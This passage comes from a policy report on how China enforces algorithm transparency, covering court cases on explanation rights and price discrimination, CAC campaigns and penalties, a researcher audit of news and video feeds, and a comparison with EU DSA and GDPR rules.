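Tang never found out why the software had flagged him. The court treated the lack of an explanation as a failure to prove the violation and reversed the penalty, which probably helped him more than an explanation of the detection model would have.

The court's summary does not cite Article 24. Tang might have had trouble using it, since the tool assessed his text more than his habits or status, and a one-day ban may not be a "major effect". Under contract law, he did not have to argue either point. But a bank does not usually breach a contract by refusing a new customer a loan, so a rejected applicant needs Article 24 much more than Tang did.

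Other official cases from 2025 are less useful to individuals. *Judicial Approaches of Shanghai Courts in Platform-Related Disputes* (Huang, 2025) describes one on the burden of proof for algorithmic recommendations. A game's promotion used elements of an animated film, and a platform's algorithm recommended the game. The plaintiff sought 500,000 yuan. The court ordered the game's developers to pay 60,000 yuan but dismissed the claim against the platform. In August 2025, the Supreme People's Court released six data cases, two of them on personal information (China Daily, *SPC emphasizes need to protect personal information*, 2025).

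### Why consumers rarely win pricing cases

Wen and Zhu found that consumers very rarely win cases over personalised prices. Most claimants allege fraud under consumer law. They have to show that they paid more than someone else, and then answer any innocent explanation the platform offers, although only the platform has the data.

In a 2019 case in Changsha, a food delivery platform showed that its delivery fees changed over time. The court held that orders placed at different times were not comparable and that the evidence did not prove data-based price discrimination. Wen and Zhu rightly find this unconvincing. Prices can vary with both the time and the customer, so the court should have asked the platform what caused the change. A platform in a 2020 Shanghai case similarly pointed to market factors.

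One customer did better against the travel company Trip.com in 2021, shortly before the PIPL took effect. The Keqiao District People's Court in Shaoxing found that the company had engaged in price discrimination. It ordered Trip.com either to let the customer use its services without accepting its privacy policy and service agreement or to stop collecting unnecessary personal information, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trip.com ordered to make exception to privacy policy*. The reported order dealt with the customer's data and did not require the company to explain the price.

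Wen and Zhu also cite a 2021 appeal judgment from Shaoxing that treated charging a price "far above the market price" as fraud. That test can apply to a hotel room sold at double the normal rate, but it will not cover most personalised overcharging, which often amounts to only a few yuan.

#### Forty-eight test rides

*科技法治典型案例集* (2026), a collection of 46 technology cases from the Beijing Party committee's office for law-based governance, describes a ride-hailing user named Li who collected far better evidence than most consumers could. Li had three phone numbers registered under his real name with the same platform. He simulated 48 bookings on identical routes while a notary recorded the results. One number consistently got lower prices, another got shorter waiting times, and the app recommended different services to each.

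He sued under the Anti-Monopoly Law, which forbids a dominant company from treating equivalent customers differently without good reason. He therefore had to argue about the platform's market power as well as its prices. The trial court dismissed the claim because he had not proved that the platform's conduct restricted competition.

The appeal court reached the same result for different reasons. It assumed for the sake of argument that the platform was dominant, but accepted the platform's explanation that the number with the lower price had qualified for a first-order coupon, which the platform supported with system records. The court attributed the small differences in waiting time to traffic and found that the order of recommendations had not taken away Li's choice.

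Li therefore got an explanation of the price difference, but only by suing. The explanation of the waiting times is weaker, because traffic should affect three numbers on the same route similarly if the searches were simultaneous, though the case summary does not establish whether they were.

The appeal court suggested that Li could still use consumer and e-commerce law. Article 24 of the PIPL also looks like a better fit than competition law, because it bans unreasonable differences in price without requiring proof of dominance.

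#### Moving the burden of proof

Wen and Zhu propose that a consumer should have to prove only that the platform collected her personal information and treated her differently. The platform would then have to show a legitimate reason. They would accept genuine market changes and ordinary promotions as legitimate reasons, including discounts for new customers within a reasonable period.

Under that rule, Li might still have lost on price, but the platform would have had to explain the waiting times. In Changsha, the platform could not have won just by showing that fees change. The proposal resembles what the Beijing Internet Court did for Tang, and both make sense because the company has the evidence.

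Some of that evidence should already exist. Article 55 requires a company to assess the impact on personal information before using automated decisions, and Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* notes that the company must keep the records for at least three years. The assessment covers the purpose and necessity of the processing, its effect on people's rights, and the safeguards. A judge could ask for the assessment, which would not explain one customer's price but might show whether the company had meant to use her spending history to set prices.

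### The four-part test from Changning

In *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查*, Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (刘彬华、赵琛琛, 2024) of the Changning District People's Court in Shanghai argue that the vague wording of Article 24 has left judges without consistent rules. They propose that judges apply the right to an explanation by working through four elements. The last column of the table applies these elements to a hypothetical borrower whom a bank's model has rejected.

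| Element | What the judge examines | The rejected borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Major effect | Whether the decision affects the person seriously enough, with distinctions between situations | Refusal of a mortgage should qualify; a slightly lower limit on a shopping account might not |
| Content | Whether the explanation is lawful and reasonable, and how far it must go | The main reasons, such as high debts, but probably not the model's code |
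| Standard | How full and clear the explanation must be in that setting | Enough for a layperson to understand the refusal and dispute an error |
| Liability | What follows under ordinary civil law | Compensation if the bank's breach caused her a loss |

The order is useful because it separates questions that are easy to confuse. For example, a bank might give the right kind of information in language no borrower can follow, which would satisfy the content element but fail the standard. The test also lets a judge demand more from a mortgage lender than from a shop that recommends shoes.

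However, the proposal does not supply the missing thresholds, and it does not bind courts. It also does not treat accuracy as a separate element. A bank could give a borrower a clear and reasonable-sounding reason that had little to do with her score. A judge could consider this under the content element, but would need a way to compare the stated reason with what the model did.

Winning damages is also difficult. The PIPL presumes that a company was at fault unless it proves otherwise, and Wang Menglu writes that a court may award up to 500,000 yuan when the financial loss is hard to determine. But Wen and Zhu report that courts often reject claims for damages because the claimant has not proved real harm. A borrower who received no explanation may find it hard to show that this harmed her, especially if the bank would have refused her the loan anyway.

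### Trade secrets in court

Companies have a legal interest in keeping their algorithms secret. *The Legal Status and Regulating Pathway of Algorithms in Private Law* notes that trade secret law can protect AI algorithms that do not qualify for a patent. Beijing courts have also protected a model's structure and parameters under unfair competition law. According to the Beijing collection, a company launched an effect that turned users into cartoon characters in June 2020, and a rival released a very similar one seven weeks later. The court ordered the rival to pay 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs.

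That judgment gives companies a stronger reason to guard their models, but it also shows that a court can examine a model closely. Technical experts compared the structure of the two models, their convolutional layers (the parts that detect visual patterns) and other features. The rival claimed that an outside developer had built its effect independently, but it produced no adequate evidence, and the court counted that against it.

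Judges could use similar methods when an individual challenges a decision. A company could show the relevant part of its model to the court alone, or to an expert who reports only on the disputed decision. Chinese civil procedure already keeps evidence containing trade secrets out of open hearings. But the claimant cannot challenge evidence she has not seen, so her lawyer or her own expert should have access under a duty of confidentiality.

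Many disputes would not require even that, because a company can often give a useful reason without revealing much about its model. The Beijing Lawyers Association, which supplied the summary of Li's case, similarly wants platforms to give a general explanation that ordinary people can understand instead of refusing outright on grounds of secrecy. Wan and Peng also think explanations can fill gaps that general transparency cannot.

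Tang's platform lost because it did not reasonably explain the basis for its finding. A company that gave specific, checkable reasons and withheld only its code would have a much stronger case.

### Does the right work in practice?

The right to an explanation has so far had little visible effect in practice. Tang and Li each obtained either some explanation of an algorithm's decision or a remedy for not getting one, but neither did so through Article 24. Companies may answer some requests without a lawsuit, but nobody appears to have published figures on how often. Such cases would rarely appear in court reports, so the evidence is not conclusive.

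A dispute over a simpler right, to get a copy of one's data, suggests how slow the process can be. On 1 November 2021, the day the PIPL took effect, a user asked a video platform for a copy of his viewing history. The platform replied that it had no such function. It sent part of the history 107 days later, the day before the first court hearing, with links instead of video titles. The trial court accepted this as "timely" because the law set no specific deadline. The appeal court upheld the result but criticised the platform's mechanical replies and long delay, and ordered it to pay the 300 yuan court fee.

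The platform in that case only had to copy records it already held. An explanation takes more work, and Article 24 does not require it to be timely.

The small sums involved also discourage people. Someone who has paid 5 yuan too much on each of 40 orders has lost 200 yuan, which is less than that court fee and surely far less than the cost of 48 notarised test rides. Some scholars conclude that individual scrutiny of algorithms achieves little and costs platforms too much, and that regulators should scrutinise them instead. This argument is fairly persuasive for small overcharges spread across millions of customers, but much less so for a refused mortgage or a closed account, where one person has a lot to lose and needs to know the reason.

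People seem even less likely to use the right against the government. In *China*, a survey chapter on automated decisions by public bodies, Wang Xixin (2026) reasons that Article 24 binds state bodies too, because the PIPL covers them and makes no exception for automated decisions. Yet he reports that no citizen has sued the government over such a decision. In 2022, officials in Henan province turned people's COVID-19 health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about a banking fraud. After a public outcry, the authorities demoted a few low-ranking officials. Wang writes that the affair left the impression that the PIPL was more or less powerless against the state.

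## How compliance is checked and violations are punished

Few people use their right to an explanation, so compliance depends mainly on regulators. Officials read what companies submit, inspect some companies on site and test live services. App stores also reject apps whose operators have not filed.

### Documents, inspections and live tests

Officials read documents for every filing, but they check ordinary algorithm filings for little more than completeness. For large models, provincial offices also test the models themselves.

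The records a platform keeps after filing may be more useful to an inspector than the filing itself. According to Cai Ming, the CAC's checklist for its 2024–25 algorithm campaign told platforms with trending lists to log the time, each term's rank and the data behind its popularity score. An inspector with those logs could recalculate the list and see whether staff had moved a term. A similar log for a personalised feed would need a separate ranking for every viewer.

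On-site inspections began with the first national algorithm campaign, in 2022. The CAC's order for it is available in English as DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* (2022). A joint group led by the CAC was to visit some internet companies, and local offices could inspect others in their areas. The order emphasized large platforms with a strong influence on public opinion. Inspectors were to check compliance and "algorithm security capabilities", which the order does not define.

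Tests of live services vary by province. During the 2026 campaign against AI misuse, Beijing's internet office combined platforms' own checks with routine patrols, technical screening and investigation of tips, according to the CAC's July summary. Guangdong's office used technical patrols, manual review, on-site supervision and *yuetan* (约谈), meetings to which officials summon a company's managers to tell them what to fix.

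Outside testers also help check compliance, at least for personal data. JD Supra's *China Monthly Data Protection Update* (2025) reports that in November 2025, after third-party tests, Shanghai's telecoms regulator named 71 apps and software kits that infringed users' rights. Testers can easily see whether an app demands a user's location before she has agreed to anything, but it is much harder for them to check whether a platform's description of its ranking algorithm is true.

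App stores do the simplest check. Huawei's store has added a special review of generative AI filings and labels. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also re-test a sample of the apps they already list, according to the CAC's September summary. A store can confirm that a filing number exists, but it cannot tell whether the company described its algorithm accurately. Stores also don't control websites, and one company in the CAC's September 2026 cases ran its chatbot on two websites without the required security assessment.

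Outsiders cannot observe most of this work. They don't know how many filings officials reject on the merits, whether anyone checks a filed description against the running system, or how often repeat inspections find the same fault. The 2022 order warned inspectors not to leak information or favour friends and relatives, but it did not tell them to publish their findings.

Published cases often give too little detail for other companies to learn much about their own risks. Arnold & Porter's *China data privacy enforcement cross border data transfer* (2025) describes a case from a local internet office and notes that the office did not disclose the company's size, its industry or the type of data involved.

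### Testing a feed from the user's side

One way to check an algorithm is to test what it does without asking the company how it works. Zhang Nan, Yan Tao and Zhang Teng (张楠、闫涛、张腾, 2024) tried this in *如何实现"黑箱"下的算法治理？* ("How can algorithms be governed inside the black box?"). Zhang Nan and Zhang Teng work at Tsinghua University, and Yan works for the provincial internet office in Shanxi.

They doubt that regulators can verify an algorithm filing. Platforms keep adjusting their algorithms, so a filed description soon becomes outdated, and regulators have no realistic population of users on which to run a filed algorithm. They also write that companies submit their full code, which officials may be unable to evaluate. The paper gives no source for this claim, and the filing system's user manual shows no requirement to submit code. Yan's job gives the claim a little more weight than it would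 have from an outsider, but the other two objections hold whether or not it is true.

#### Seven accounts on four apps

The researchers chose two news apps, which they call J and T, and two short-video apps, D and K. They registered seven new phone numbers and opened seven accounts on each app. They used five accounts to simulate users with a single interest and two as controls.

From 21 to 26 February 2022, each account logged in ten times and went through the first 30 items each time. The single-interest accounts liked, saved or commented on items in their own category and ignored everything else. The control accounts only browsed. This gave 300 items per account on each app, or 8,400 in total. The researchers sorted them into nine categories for news and fourteen for video.

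The table shows how many of the 30 items on app J matched each user's interest.

| User's interest | Login 1 | Login 3 | Login 5 | Login 8 | Login 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd stories | 9 | 14 | 20 | 27 | 21 |
| Celebrities | 3 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 22 |
| Food | 6 | 17 | 6 | 25 | 29 |
| World politics and the military | 3 | 19 | 26 | 26 | 27 |
| History | 2 | 17 | 20 | 25 | 23 |

J began showing the military fan matching content after two logins, and at the ninth login 29 of the 30 items were about the military. The control accounts saw roughly the same mix throughout.

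App T based its recommendations on the phone rather than the account, so accounts with opposite interests saw much the same items when they used the same phone. App K responded strongly only to an interest in sport. App J promoted some topics regardless of the account's interests. Of the 300 items it showed the celebrity fan, 96 were odd stories, although that account had never interacted with any.

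The researchers conclude that feeds narrow what users with a single interest see. They report that in the last three logins, matching items made up more than 90% of the total on J and D and about 60% on K. The figure for J is too high, because their own table shows that the five accounts together received 361 matching items out of 450, or 80%, and only the food and military fans were above 90%.

#### How far the method could go

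The experiment convincingly shows that outsiders can measure differences between feeds, but it is weaker evidence of what those differences mean. Each app had only one account per interest, so some of the variation may be chance, and the food fan's drop from 17 items to 6 suggests that chance can have a large effect. The accounts were also unrealistic, since hardly any real person likes every military story and ignores everything else. J's odd stories might reflect an editorial choice, as the researchers believe, or what most new users click on.

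It also did not test compliance, because it ended three days before the Algorithm Provisions took effect. The Provisions also set no limit on how much of a feed may cover one subject, so a regulator who found that 29 items out of 30 were about the military would still have to explain which rule the platform had broken.

The researchers see their trial as a first step. They want regulators to get large numbers of phone numbers from telecoms operators and run simulated users for longer periods. Without needing the platform's cooperation, regulators could use these accounts to check whether the off switch works, whether a feed for minors is suitable, and whether an app leads some users towards illegal content.

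Test accounts look most useful for checking the switch that turns off personalisation. An official could give one group of accounts a viewing history of cookery videos and another a viewing history of war films, switch off personalisation on all of them, and compare the feeds. If the cookery accounts still got more cookery videos than the others, the switch would not be working. Each account would need its own phone, because an app like T would otherwise make the result meaningless.

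Using more accounts won't remove some of the method's limits. A thousand new accounts with regular habits might look unusual to a platform, which could then treat them differently from real users. Simulated viewers also cannot test how a delivery app assigns orders, because that requires couriers on real streets. Measuring a feed shows what content it favours without explaining why.

The researchers want the accounts to protect users' rights and also to track which contested topics a platform promotes, so that officials can change its recommendations where necessary. The accounts could therefore be used to protect users' choices or to restrict what they see.

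### What each violation can cost

The penalty depends more on which law a company has broken than on how badly it explained its algorithm.

| Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Making ranking rules more transparent and explainable (Algorithm Provisions, Article 12) | None |
| Publishing an outline, explaining decisions with a major influence, filing (Articles 16, 17 and 24) | Any penalty in a higher law. Otherwise a warning or public criticism and an order to correct, then suspension of updates and 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the company refuses or the case is serious |
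| Honest filing materials | Cancellation of the filing and a warning; 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases |
| Protecting workers and pricing fairly (Articles 20 and 21) | Whatever other laws and rules provide |
| Personal information duties, including explanations on request (PIPL) | A warning and an order to correct; up to 1 million yuan for refusing; up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases |
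| Assessing and filing generative AI services | Any penalty in a higher law. Otherwise a warning, an order to correct, and suspension of the service |
| Network security (Cybersecurity Law) | Up to 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for a responsible individual |

Article 12 carries no penalty because it only encourages companies to act. Where a duty does carry a penalty, companies can usually avoid it by correcting the violation. If a platform has not published an outline of its algorithm, officials normally have to order it to do so before they can fine it, and they can fine a platform that complies at once only if the case is serious. The fine therefore punishes companies more for defying the regulator than for keeping users uninformed.

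The Cybersecurity Law's maximum penalties apply from January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter*. They are high enough to matter to a medium-sized company, but they are mostly for security failures and prohibited content, so they rarely affect how a company explains an algorithm.

The largest fines have been imposed under data law. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8.02 billion yuan, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). That is about 80,000 times the maximum fine under the Algorithm Provisions. In September 2023 the CAC fined CNKI, a database of academic papers, 50 million yuan over its handling of personal information.

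The CAC's procedural rules for formal penalties, in force since 2023, have 56 articles covering opening a case, gathering evidence, hearings, the decision and its delivery to the company, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2023). An official who only wants a platform to rewrite a notice will usually find it easier to summon its managers than to follow this procedure.

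### The algorithm campaigns of 2022 and 2024–25

The CAC has mostly enforced the Algorithm Provisions through special campaigns. These are time-limited drives in which companies first inspect and correct themselves.

The 2022 campaign ran from 8 April to early December. Companies had to review their algorithms against the new Provisions, file them and appoint staff responsible for algorithm security. Inspectors were to report problems to the company and set a deadline for fixing them. The CAC also wanted platforms to use their algorithms to spread "positive energy", an official term for uplifting and approved content. The clearest public result is the register, whose first entries appeared in August. There is much less public information about what the inspectors found.

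Four agencies ordered the next algorithm campaign on 12 November 2024, and it lasted until 14 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance* describes its aim as more transparent and fairer algorithms. Its checklist was far more specific than the Provisions, as these items from Cai's account show:

| Subject | What platforms had to do |
|---|---|
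| Interest tags | Let users skip choosing tags, and show them the ones in use; recommend less of a subject after a user taps "not interested" |
| Off switch | Keep the app usable after a user switches recommendations off, without frequent pop-ups asking her to switch them on again |
| Trending lists | Publish the principles, the basis for ranking and the main factors, with examples |
| Prices | Give every user the same original price for the same product; explain the rules for discounts |
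| Coupons | Tell a user the real reason why she could not claim one |
| Internal controls | Review how algorithms work and assess their security regularly |

The coupon rule gives shoppers a small right to an explanation. A lost coupon would hardly count as a "major influence" under Article 17 of the Provisions, but the checklist still entitles the shopper to the real reason. The rule on trending lists also goes beyond Article 16, which does not require disclosing factors or examples.

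Cai reads the checklist as barring platforms from using the "black box" nature of their algorithms as an excuse not to explain how they prevent compulsive use. He suggests that platforms include flow charts or pseudocode (a plain outline of a program's steps) in both the public statement and the self-assessment report. An inspector could follow these more easily than a paragraph about "optimising user experience", though many users would struggle with the pseudocode.

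The pricing rule has a gap because a platform can show every customer the same original price and still charge them different amounts by giving them different coupons. A tester who compared only original prices would miss this. Cai thinks it is acceptable to send coupons for baby products to parents, but sees a legal risk in giving some of those parents smaller discounts because they earn more.

The checklist probably did more than the Provisions to define a good explanation. But it was guidance for a three-month campaign, and its items carry fines only if they repeat a duty in a binding rule. The results were mixed, and the CAC itself later called some of the platforms' new controls ineffective.

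### Action against unfiled services and missing labels

Regulators have acted more openly against companies that skip a required step. Shanghai's internet office found several generative AI platforms that had not carried out the mandatory security assessment, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. On 16 September 2025 the CAC published ten enforcement cases, including one against a technology company in Zhejiang. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* links that case to the security assessment for deep synthesis. In another case from the same enforcement drive, vending machines illegally processed images of people's faces, according to MLex's *China flags sensitive personal data, AI violations in latest enforcement push* (2025).

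Such cases are easy to prove because the only question is whether the company did the assessment. Public notices do not always make clear whether the company had also failed to file.

Missing labels became the main target of enforcement after the labelling rules took effect in September 2025. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that by mid-February 2026 regulators had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a drive against unlabelled AI content. The OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a later total. Many of the accounts in these totals had also invented stories or impersonated public figures, so the totals don't show how many were penalised for a missing label alone.

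In the best-known labelling case, the CAC summoned the operators of three ByteDance products in April 2026: the video editor CapCut, the AI character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina (Jiang, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, 2026). It found that they had breached the Cybersecurity Law, the Generative AI Measures and the labelling rules (TechNode, *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content*, 2026). Official action included inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible (China Daily, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026).

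The case shows that the CAC is willing to name products from one of China's largest technology companies. Anyone could also check compliance in this case by generating a video and looking for the label.

### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

The CAC launched a broader campaign in April 2026. The first phase dealt with problems with AI products, including unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned data and missing labels. The second dealt with what people made with those products, such as false news, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and material harmful to children.

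| Official totals | First phase, reported 6 July | Second phase, reported 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, apps and other AI products | More than 14,000 | More than 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |

In the first phase regulators also took down more than 1,300 AI goods for sale and nine open-source datasets.

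The total of 14,000 products can't be used to estimate how many companies had failed to file a model, because it includes AI agents, which one platform can host in great numbers, and the CAC did not break it down by violation. For comparison, 1,112 generative AI services had completed their filing by the end of August. The CAC's term, *chuzhi* (处置, "dealt with"), could mean anything from a correction to a shutdown.

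The CAC also relayed what companies had done to improve. DeepSeek had added software to detect abnormal samples when it collects training data, and Zhipu, another model developer, had built a system to catch users who change their intentions partway through a conversation. The CAC did not publish tests of how well these measures work, though they may well be useful.

Most of the second-phase examples were about content. Some accounts had used AI to rewrite classic novels as lurid nonsense, and others had faked disaster scenes or put celebrities' faces on dancers. A separate notice in June covered accounts that spread false military information, according to Jiang's *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (2026). One group of cases involved AI services whose agents produced sexual material or other content harmful to minors. Operators who refused to correct this faced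 warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. The CAC masked account and service names with asterisks, so readers cannot look most of them up.

#### The ten cases of September 2026

On 15 September the CAC published another ten enforcement cases, only two of which concern AI rules. The others include a hacked company website, a hospital that left patient records poorly protected, and a disgruntled employee who planted malicious code.

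A company in Sichuan ran a WeChat mini program that offered AI chat and image generation. It did not add visible labels or hidden metadata to its output, and it had not met the security assessment requirement. Regulators ordered the mini program offline.

The other company, in Jiangsu, ran the two websites mentioned above, which passed users' questions to several companies' large models and returned the answers. This kind of business is known as an "API relay station". The company had not done a security assessment. The local office ordered it to correct this, gave it a warning and dealt with the people responsible.

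Neither AI case led to a fine, but six of the other eight cases did. The CAC did not publish the amounts or explain why one AI service had to close while the other was allowed to make corrections. The reason may be that the Sichuan company had broken more rules.

### What the known cases punish

The cases sort fairly clearly by violation.

| What regulators punished | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
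| Illegal or harmful content | False disaster scenes, impersonation, sexual chatbots | Content removed, accounts penalised, some services closed |
| Failure to file or assess | The Jiangsu websites, the Shanghai platforms | Correction orders, warnings |
| Missing AI labels | ByteDance's three products, the Sichuan mini program | Correction orders, warnings, one service taken offline |
| Poor explanation of an algorithm | No known case | – |

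None of these published cases punished a company for explaining an algorithm badly. In August 2025, Beijing ordered large platforms to publish outlines of their algorithms but did not penalise them for past failures. The platform that had mislabelled Tang's post did lose for lack of an explanation, but to a private claimant rather than a regulator.

Didi's fine of 8.02 billion yuan comes closest to a penalty for failing to explain an algorithm. According to Chambers, Didi's violations included failing to explain clearly to people how it processed their personal information. They also included illegal and excessive data collection, and there is no way to tell how much of the fine was for the poor explanation. Explaining which data an app collects is also different from explaining how it sets a passenger's fare.

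One of the ten September cases also involved poor notice about data rather than a poor explanation of an algorithm. A property company in Chongqing used more than ten cameras to collect over 5,000 customers' facial records, partly to match buyers with the agents who had brought them in. It did not tell customers truthfully and fully why it was collecting the images or how it would use them, and it did not get their separate consent. The local office warned and fined the company.

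Local offices may have punished companies for poor explanations without publicising it, so the lack of known cases does not prove there were none. But a lack of cases would fit the rules, since nobody has written a standard for how much an outline must contain. Companies can also usually avoid punishment by adding a sentence or two when asked.

### Quiet correction and the public record

In a local campaign on personal data described by JD Supra, officials interviewed 52 companies, carried out 24 on-site inspections and brought five penalty cases, four of which they disclosed. That is about one penalty case for every ten companies interviewed, which suggests that checks rarely end in a formal penalty.

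Officials have good reasons to prefer informal pressure to fines. A fine of 100,000 yuan is negligible for a company the size of ByteDance, and imposing it requires a full procedure. Officials who summon the managers may get a new button in the app within weeks, which helps users more than the fine would. They can also ask for things the law does not clearly require, as the coupon rule shows. Engineers may speak more openly about a fault if they don't expect everything they say to be used as evidence. This kind of pressure, rather than a penalty under the Algorithm Provisions, led delivery platforms to make changes in 2026 such as ending most fines for lateness.

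When the regulator handles corrections privately, outsiders can't judge the result. If Beijing's regulator tells a video platform that its outline is too vague and the platform rewrites it, other companies don't learn how much detail is required. Users can't tell whether the regulator asked for many changes and got only a few. Researchers can't tell whether officials treat a well-connected company more gently than a small one. A company that returns to its old practices after the campaign has no public finding against it.

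The campaigns' record partly supports this criticism. The CAC has admitted that some platforms corrected problems selectively, and three years after the Provisions took effect it was still working on basics such as off switches and notices. Fines might not have done better, given how small they are. But a quick correction is worth less if it doesn't last, and outsiders have no list of corrections to check against the apps a year later.

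A correction can also be public, which makes the choice less stark. The CAC named the delivery, travel and shopping platforms that made commitments under its negative list, and it named ByteDance's three products. It could do the same for explanations by publishing the old notice, the new one and the reason for the change. That would take little time and reveal no trade secrets, since both notices were written for the public. After a few dozen such examples, companies would understand reasonably well what "main operating mechanisms" means, and a regulator could more fairly fine companies that ignored it.

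## European Union rules compared

The European Union regulates algorithmic transparency through several laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers platforms' feeds and moderation, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over automated decisions about them, and the AI Act covers AI systems and the models behind them. Companies file much less in advance than they do in China, but they must disclose more to outsiders and to the people a decision affects.

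The DSA and the GDPR already apply in full. The AI Act takes effect in stages, and in July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 and enforceable since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
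| Notices about chatbots and labels on AI-generated content | In force since 2 August 2026, eleven months after China's labelling rules |
| High-risk systems in areas such as credit, hiring and education | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

### One video app under both systems

In 2022 Sheehan and Du called the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) the closest parallel to China's algorithm register, but it was not yet clear what kind of transparency the DSA would produce. The table shows how both systems would apply to a short-video app with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the level at which the European Commission can designate it a "very large online platform" with extra duties.

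| Who | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | An outline of the feed's principles, purpose and main mechanisms; an off switch | The main parameters, with reasons for their relative importance; a feed that does not use profiling |
| Creator whose video the app hides or demotes | An explanation if the effect on her interests is major | A statement of reasons, and a complaint procedure that software alone may not decide |
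| Regulator | The filing and self-assessment report; more on inspection | A yearly risk assessment and audit report; on request, an account of the algorithm's design, logic, functioning and testing |
| Independent auditor | No required role | A yearly audit of the company's compliance |
| Researcher | The public register entry | Publicly accessible data; internal data for approved projects |
| General public | The register entry and the company's own statement | The risk assessment and audit report, minus confidential parts; an archive of advertisements |

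The viewer gains least from the European rules. Article 27 of the DSA requires the company to tell her which criteria matter most and why, information that Douyin's formula leaves out. But the company does not have to disclose the actual weights, and it puts the explanation in its terms and conditions, which few people read.

China requires every recommendation service to offer an off switch, while the EU requires only very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling. The EU is stricter about where platforms put the control. A platform that offers several ways of ranking must let users choose between them directly from the part of the app that shows the ranked content. Amap's switch, which is four menus deep, would probably not meet this requirement.

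The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives creators much stronger rights to an explanation. A Chinese platform wrongly labelled Tang's post as AI-written and hid it, and its failure to give reasons counted against it only after he sued. Under the DSA, the platform would have had to tell him, when it hid the post, the facts behind its decision, the rule it applied and whether software was involved. Neither system entitles creators to learn why an ordinary video ranked low.

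The largest difference is in researchers' access to platform data. The Chinese researchers who tested news and video feeds had to simulate viewers with seven accounts on each app. A European team can ask a national regulator to approve a project on a systemic risk, such as harm to minors. If the regulator approves it, the platform must provide the data the project needs, though the platform can ask for changes to the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. Outsiders can then check a company's account of its feed against its records.

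The audits are not fully independent because the platform picks and pays the auditor, although the law limits the other business the two may do together. The platform also writes its own risk assessment, as Chinese companies do with the self-assessment report, but the European company has to publish a version of it, so critics can find the gaps.

### What the Commission has punished under the DSA

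The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) was for transparency failures. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three breaches by the social network X: a misleading "blue checkmark" for paying users, an inadequate archive of advertisements and a failure to give researchers proper access to data.

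| Company | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | Misleading checkmark, advertising archive, researchers' access | €120 million |
| Temu, 2026 | Poor risk assessment, including of its recommender systems | €200 million |
| TikTok, February and November 2026 | Addictive design; a feed that draws users into "rabbit holes" | Preliminary findings |
| Meta, December 2026 | Poor assessment and control of the risk from scam advertisements | Preliminary findings |

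The €120 million fine on X was nearly 10,000 times the maximum under China's Algorithm Provisions. The Commission opened the case in December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*) and took almost two years to issue the fine. A Chinese algorithm campaign lasts a few months and can change an app within weeks.

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the shopping platform Temu did not properly assess how its recommender systems and influencer promotions could spread illegal products. The European Commission treated the poor assessment itself as a particularly serious breach. In China, officials can return a weak self-assessment report for correction, but no company is known to have been fined for one.

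The TikTok case examines how a feed works in the most detail. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. An earlier finding concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and heavy personalisation, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that TikTok had identified some of the "rabbit hole" problems in its own risk assessments, but that investigators found it had neither analysed them properly nor set suitable safeguards.

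Officials told journalists that, to their knowledge, the Commission's case against TikTok was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world. That is true only in a narrow sense, because China had already told platforms in its 2024–25 campaign to address narrow feeds and compulsive use, but through a general checklist rather than a case against a named company. TikTok can read the Commission's evidence and reply before any decision. The public already knows the Commission's objections, which is more than it usually learns from a private correction in China.

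Assessments can remain poor for years even when they are published. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the risk of scam advertisements stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly reports on Facebook and Instagram. Neither of the two fines in the table was for a vague Article 27 notice, so European companies also have little guidance on how much detail a notice about a feed needs.

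### Reasons for an individual decision

The GDPR is the main European law for a person rejected by a bank's software. Article 22 generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision.

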